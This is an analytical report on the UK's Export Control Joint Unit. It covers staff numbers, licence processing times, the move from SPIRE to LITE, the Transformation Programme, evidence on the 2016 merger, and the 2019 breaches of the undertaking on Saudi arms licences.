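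On 15 July the sub-committee questioned ministers from DBT, the FCDO and the MOD together, each accompanied by a departmental official. It had announced that it would ask whether the control regime was transparent, effective and "properly enforced", with particular attention to Israel and Sudan (Business and Trade Sub-Committee on Economic Security, Arms and Export Controls, 2026). The official transcript shows that one member each from the foreign affairs and international development committees joined the session, which restored a little of the old joint arrangement. DBT was renamed within a week. The sub-committee has since changed its name to match, and its correspondence about the hearing continued into late August (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Sub-Committee on Economic Security, Arms and Export Controls).

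## Staff numbers, speed and the evidence on joint working

### How many people work in the unit

About 145 people worked in ECJU at the end of 2024, most of them employed by the host department. The Department for International Trade gave an MP these figures for its own staff in the unit:

| 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 80 | 80 | 84 | 93 | 91 |

The figures leave out staff from the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. Sir Alan Duncan told the Committees on Arms Export Controls in June 2018 that the Foreign Office had 13 people working on export licensing. The host department's part of the unit was almost the same size in 2018 as ECO, the organisation it came from, which had 79 staff in 2015.

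Not all of these people handle applications. In December 2023 the Department for Business and Trade counted 54 officials who did, of whom 28 worked in licensing, 19 assessed the goods and 7 dealt with enforcement. Three months later, Ghani told an MP that the figure was 48.61 full-time equivalents, with 26.5 in licensing, 19.61 in technical assessment and 2.5 in enforcement.

The two figures measure different things, so the apparent cut may not be real. One is a headcount and the other is in full-time equivalents, which count someone who works three days a week as 0.6. The first question also covered all officials who worked on applications, while the second covered only those who did nothing else. That may explain most of the drop in enforcement staff. The technical unit had probably grown, because 19.61 full-time equivalents means at least 20 people.

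Vacancies were a bigger problem. According to the Committees on Arms Export Controls' *Developments in UK Strategic Export Controls* (2022), 21 of 65 posts were empty in May 2022, including 6 of the 15 in the Licensing Unit. The 65 posts presumably covered only some of DIT's teams, since the department counted 91 people in the unit that year. Nick Radiven of Prospect, a civil service union, had told the inquiry that 3 of the 13 posts in the Technical Assessment Unit were vacant and that two more staff were still in training. By December 2023 the Licensing and Technical Assessment Units each had more people than they had previously had posts, so recruitment had a large effect if the teams' boundaries stayed the same.

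The fullest count is in the UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2024* (2025):

| | Posts, 1 January 2024 | People in post | Posts, end of 2024 | People in post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBT | 126 | 113 | 129 | 120 |
| FCDO | 19 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| MOD | 10 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| Total | 155 | 139 | 157 | 145 |

DBT's figures include a temporary team building LITE, the new licensing system. The FCDO and MOD figures leave out specialists elsewhere in those departments who contribute advice. Even so, the MOD's team is very small for a body that advises on thousands of applications, and three of its ten posts were empty at the end of the year. The Engineering and Machinery Alliance, a trade body, had earlier told MPs that ECJU seemed to lack experienced staff, "particularly within the Ministry of Defence".

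In 2022 the committees asked the government to publish staff numbers every year by grade, post and parent department. Ministers gave the departmental totals for 2024, without grades, but left staff numbers out of the report for 2025, so the latest such count is from the end of 2024.

### Speed against the targets

ECJU aims to complete 70% of SIEL applications within 20 working days and 99% within 60. The time an exporter takes to answer a request for information does not count towards these targets.

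At the 2018 hearing, the MP Ranil Jayawardena said that the unit was processing 82% of SIELs within 20 days, up from 2015. The figure was almost certainly for 2016, the year the committees were examining. By 2020 the proportion had fallen to 62%. It recovered to 69% in 2021 and fell back to 62% in 2022. Since 2023 officials have published separate results for SPIRE, the old system, and LITE:

| | SPIRE, within 20 days | SPIRE, within 60 days | LITE, within 20 days | LITE, within 60 days |
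|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 70% | 99% | 70% | 99% |
| 2023 | 52% | 87% | 38% | 92% |
| 2024 | 60% | 84% | 47% | 93% |
| 2025 | 51% | 72% | 53% | 91% |
| January to March 2026 | 55% | 78% | 66% | 92% |

The 60-day target dates from 2013, and the UK Government has met it only in 2014 and 2016. ECJU opened halfway through 2016, so it has never met the target in a full calendar year of operation.

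SPIRE counts time from the day a company submits its application, while LITE counts from the company's most recent amendment, so LITE's results look better than they would under SPIRE's method. If the etching company corrects its application after 15 working days and gets a licence 15 working days later, SPIRE records 30 days, which misses the 20-day target, while LITE records 15, which meets it.

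The mix of cases has changed too. Most routine applications moved to LITE during 2025, leaving SPIRE with a small remainder of probably awkward cases. The two systems time cases differently, but combining their figures gives a rough overall trend: about 51% of cases were completed within 20 days in 2023, 56% in 2024, 53% in 2025 and 65% in early 2026.

Ministers were less careful about this in their foreword to the 2024 report, where they wrote that ECJU had processed 15,464 SIEL applications that year, "completing 60% within 20 working days". The total covered both systems, but the 60% covered only SPIRE.

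Open individual licences have a less demanding target of 60% within 60 working days. ECJU reached 45% on SPIRE in 2024 and 55% in 2025, then exceeded the target with 67% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

### Why applications take longer

The government blames a rise in complex applications, while the total number has stayed fairly steady. Officials have had to check exports against expanding sanctions on Russia, look closely at goods for the Israeli armed forces, and apply the tougher military end-use control to China. They have also reviewed existing licences when conditions in a country changed, and given priority to exports for Ukraine.

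This is plausible, since difficult cases need advice from more people and refusals have risen. But the unit was slow in 2025 even though it issued only 10,416 standard individual export licences (SIELs), compared with an average of 12,405 a year from 2008 to 2024.

Some of the poor results come from clearing old cases. In 2024 the unit cut its backlog of SIEL applications older than 60 days by over 450, and every such case counts as late when it closes. Even if all of them were on SPIRE, excluding them would raise that year's 60-day figure only from 84% to about 88%.

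The worst delays matter more to exporters than the averages. The Engineering and Machinery Alliance said some firms had waited up to six months and lost orders. It partly blamed Brexit, which had brought exports to the EU within the controls for the first time.

### From SPIRE to LITE

SPIRE was about ten years old in 2018, when Graham Stuart told MPs that LITE would replace it during 2019. LITE produced its first licensing decision in the third quarter of 2021. In March 2024 only 130 exporters were using it. Ghani planned to open it to everyone that April, but it opened in September.

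After that, the move from SPIRE to LITE was quick. LITE handled 87% of SIELs in 2025, and ECJU added Form 680 applications, for the release of classified material, to it the same year. But companies still made 428 of their 444 applications for open individual licences through SPIRE. The unit was still running both systems in 2026, seven years after SPIRE was due to close.

Running two systems takes up staff time because case officers and advisers have to switch between them, tell developers what needs fixing, and help exporters who are new to LITE. LITE's support service received more than 12,600 enquiries in 2025, nearly as many as the 13,353 SIEL applications made on the system. Performance against the 20-day target dropped noticeably early that year, when large numbers of applications arrived on LITE.

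LITE also made the unit harder to scrutinise from early 2023 to early 2025, because officials could not extract complete and accurate licensing data from the system. They reclassified their figures as "Official Statistics in Development" in December 2024 and have kept the label, although the figures now cover both systems in full.

The clearest improvement is in appeals. The median time to decide one fell from 106 days in 2024 to 36 in 2025, which the government attributes to extra staff and to exporters filing appeals directly in LITE.

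### The Transformation Programme

The government had announced a reform of the unit in March 2021, before LITE was in use. The MOD's *Defence and Security Industrial Strategy* included an "ECJU Transformation Programme", which was expected to cost around £3 million. It aimed to improve transparency and customer service and to find out where a shortage of staff or expertise was causing delays. The Committees on Arms Export Controls learned about the programme from the MOD's document, not from DIT, which ran the unit. They asked for the terms of reference but did not get them. Radiven said that managers had consulted his union but were delivering the programme in a "top-down" way.

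The programme closed in December 2022. In early 2023 the Government Internal Audit Agency gave ECJU a "Moderate" assurance opinion. The auditors had observed meetings, read the programme's documents and talked to the team. According to Ghani, they found good practice in reporting, governance and risk management, but said DBT had lessons to learn about when to consider the business case and benefits management.

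The opinion is about how well officials ran the programme and is not evidence that licensing became faster. The share of SIELs completed within 20 days fell from 62% to about 51% in 2023, the first year after the programme closed. This does not prove that the programme failed, because the military end-use control was generating many difficult cases that year.

The committees wanted the National Audit Office, which reports to Parliament, to review the unit's structure, performance and value for money two years after the programme ended. In the UK Government's *First joint report of the Committees on Arms Export Controls* (2023), ministers replied that the internal auditors would continue to check the unit's work, but did not agree to an outside review.

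A "continuous improvement" scheme followed, and ECJU recruited a dedicated team for it in 2025. That year managers began using daily and weekly data to find blockages. They introduced a quicker process for simple refusals and started assessing some complex applications in batches of similar cases. One advisory team tried out an automated tool for sorting cases.

Results have since improved. On LITE, the unit completed 63% of SIELs within 20 days in the last quarter of 2025 and 66% in the first quarter of 2026. The contribution of the new methods is hard to determine because staff and exporters were also getting used to LITE.

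### Evidence that the merger helped

ECO alone would have had to deal with the same sanctions and the same computer project, so slow licensing does not show that joining the teams in 2016 was a mistake. The best evidence on the merger comes from the 2018 hearing, when the unit was nearly two years old and many of those involved could remember the old arrangement.

Catherine West, a Labour MP, said one major stakeholder had seen no noticeable effect on licensing, and asked what evidence there was of improvement. Edward Bell, the head of the unit, answered that he could not "demonstrate the improvement in terms of metrics", because the merger had not fundamentally changed a system in which one department regulates and others advise. Performance against the targets had not got worse.

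Bell based his argument on what he saw in the office, where colleagues from the three departments got up and talked through cases in a way they could not when they worked in different buildings. He said working together also made it easier to develop policy and prepare for hearings like that one.

Duncan was more enthusiastic, calling the unit a success and saying the Foreign Office beat its deadlines in over 90% of cases, but he gave no pre-merger figure for comparison. Bell was right not to claim credit for the 82% that Jayawardena had quoted earlier in the session, since more than half of 2016 had passed before the unit opened.

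In *Committees publish Joint Report on Government's Arms Export Controls Policy* (2018), the Committees on Arms Export Controls were not persuaded of the merger's benefits and asked the government for clear evidence of them. They noted Bell's admission and industry's view that the merger had made "no perceptible difference" to the processing of applications. They also suggested bringing in staff from the Department for International Development, the only advisory department outside the unit. That gap closed when the Foreign Office absorbed the department in 2020.

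In their annual report for 2017, ministers wrote that they had "seen the benefits of the Unit, through closer cross-Whitehall coordination" (UK Government (2018)). This restates the purpose of the merger but does not measure the result. The government's formal reply to the committees appeared on 29 November 2018 as the Committees on Arms Export Controls' *UK arms exports during 2016* (2018). In response to the separate complaint that licensing data was hard to use, the government promised to consider better presentation and pointed to LITE.

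Officials could have provided better evidence by comparing how long each adviser took to respond, or how often departments disagreed, before and after July 2016. Without such figures, Bell's account is believable but modest, and it describes convenience more than better decisions.

His argument also depends on staff sharing an office, and fewer of them now do. DBT has expanded its ECJU teams in Darlington, in north-east England, to recruit from a wider pool. In 2025, nine years after the merger, the unit was still introducing standard procedures to make decisions consistent across departments.

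### The Saudi licences of 2019

A year after Bell's evidence, the unit failed at the kind of coordination he had described. On 20 June 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that the government had acted unlawfully by licensing arms for Saudi Arabia without assessing whether the Saudi-led coalition had broken international law in Yemen. The government undertook to the court not to grant new licences for arms that the Saudis might use in that war. It made a promise to Parliament that also covered Saudi Arabia's coalition partners.

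The first licence to break the undertaking was for a single air cooler worth £200. A French company was going to fit it in a military vehicle for the Royal Saudi Land Forces. Truss (2019), in *Arms and Military Equipment Exports to Saudi Arabia*, gave Parliament the sequence of events:

- On 3 June the FCO recommended approval because these forces were not operating in Yemen.
- On 4 June the MOD also recommended approval.
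- On 18 June the British embassy in Riyadh told the FCO that some of the troops were in Yemen. The FCO did not know that the licence was still waiting to be issued, and did not tell DIT.
- On 26 June, six days after the undertaking, DIT issued the licence.

The second case, which is harder to excuse, concerned 260 radio spares for the same forces, worth £435,450. The FCO recommended approval in early June, but the MOD did not reply until 26 July, eight weeks after it received the application. DIT issued the licence three days later. By then the FCO had known about the deployment for almost six weeks but had not changed its advice. The exporter had shipped 180 of the items before DIT revoked the licence in September.

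A third breach involved an unused open licence for repairing equipment that blocks roadside bombs. Issuing two more licences broke the promise to Parliament. One was for radar parts for the United Arab Emirates navy, and the other was for fuel gauges for F-16 aircraft, including Jordan's. Officials had believed Jordan was not taking part in the war.

*Letter to the Committees on Arms Export Controls* (Truss, 2019) says that the FCO found the problem on 9 September during a routine look at the quarterly licensing statistics of DIT, which, like the FCO, was one of the unit's three parent departments. An MP asked the FCO why its officials in ECJU had not told the DIT officials working beside them about the deployment. Ministers replied that an investigation was under way.

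The question was based on the assumption that the FCO's team in the unit had received the news from Riyadh. Truss's account establishes only that "the FCO" received it. Officials in the FCO's main building may not have passed it on to their own licensing team, in which case seating that team next to DIT could not have helped.

Jonathan Mills, a senior official from the Department for Work and Pensions, led the investigation. According to *Liz Truss cleared over breaches of ban on UK arms sales* (Merrick, 2020), he found that the government's processes were "not sufficient" to make sure it kept its commitments. Departments had failed to share information properly and were confused about which countries were involved in the war. They also had not set up a way to catch licences that advisers had cleared but DIT had not yet issued. Mills found no evidence that ministers had been involved in the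 decisions.

By then DIT had introduced new checks. Licensing officers filled in a checklist for each military application involving the coalition, and ministers saw every recommendation to grant a licence. Senior officials from the three departments also met every week, and at these meetings the FCO and the MOD had to confirm that their earlier advice was still up to date. Mills thought these steps dealt with the shortcomings, according to Truss (2020), though he warned that further breaches were still possible.

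ECJU already held a weekly case conference, which Bell had described to MPs in 2018, but it was for cases on which departments disagreed. All the departments had agreed on the air cooler and the radio spares, so they had no reason to discuss them again. The unit was set up to settle disagreements between departments and had no reliable way of noticing that a fact had changed.

The restrictions also created a backlog of Saudi cases. Officials began clearing it after a ministerial statement in July 2020, and later that year the official Amanda Brooks told a House of Commons hearing that they had dealt with more than 500 cases.
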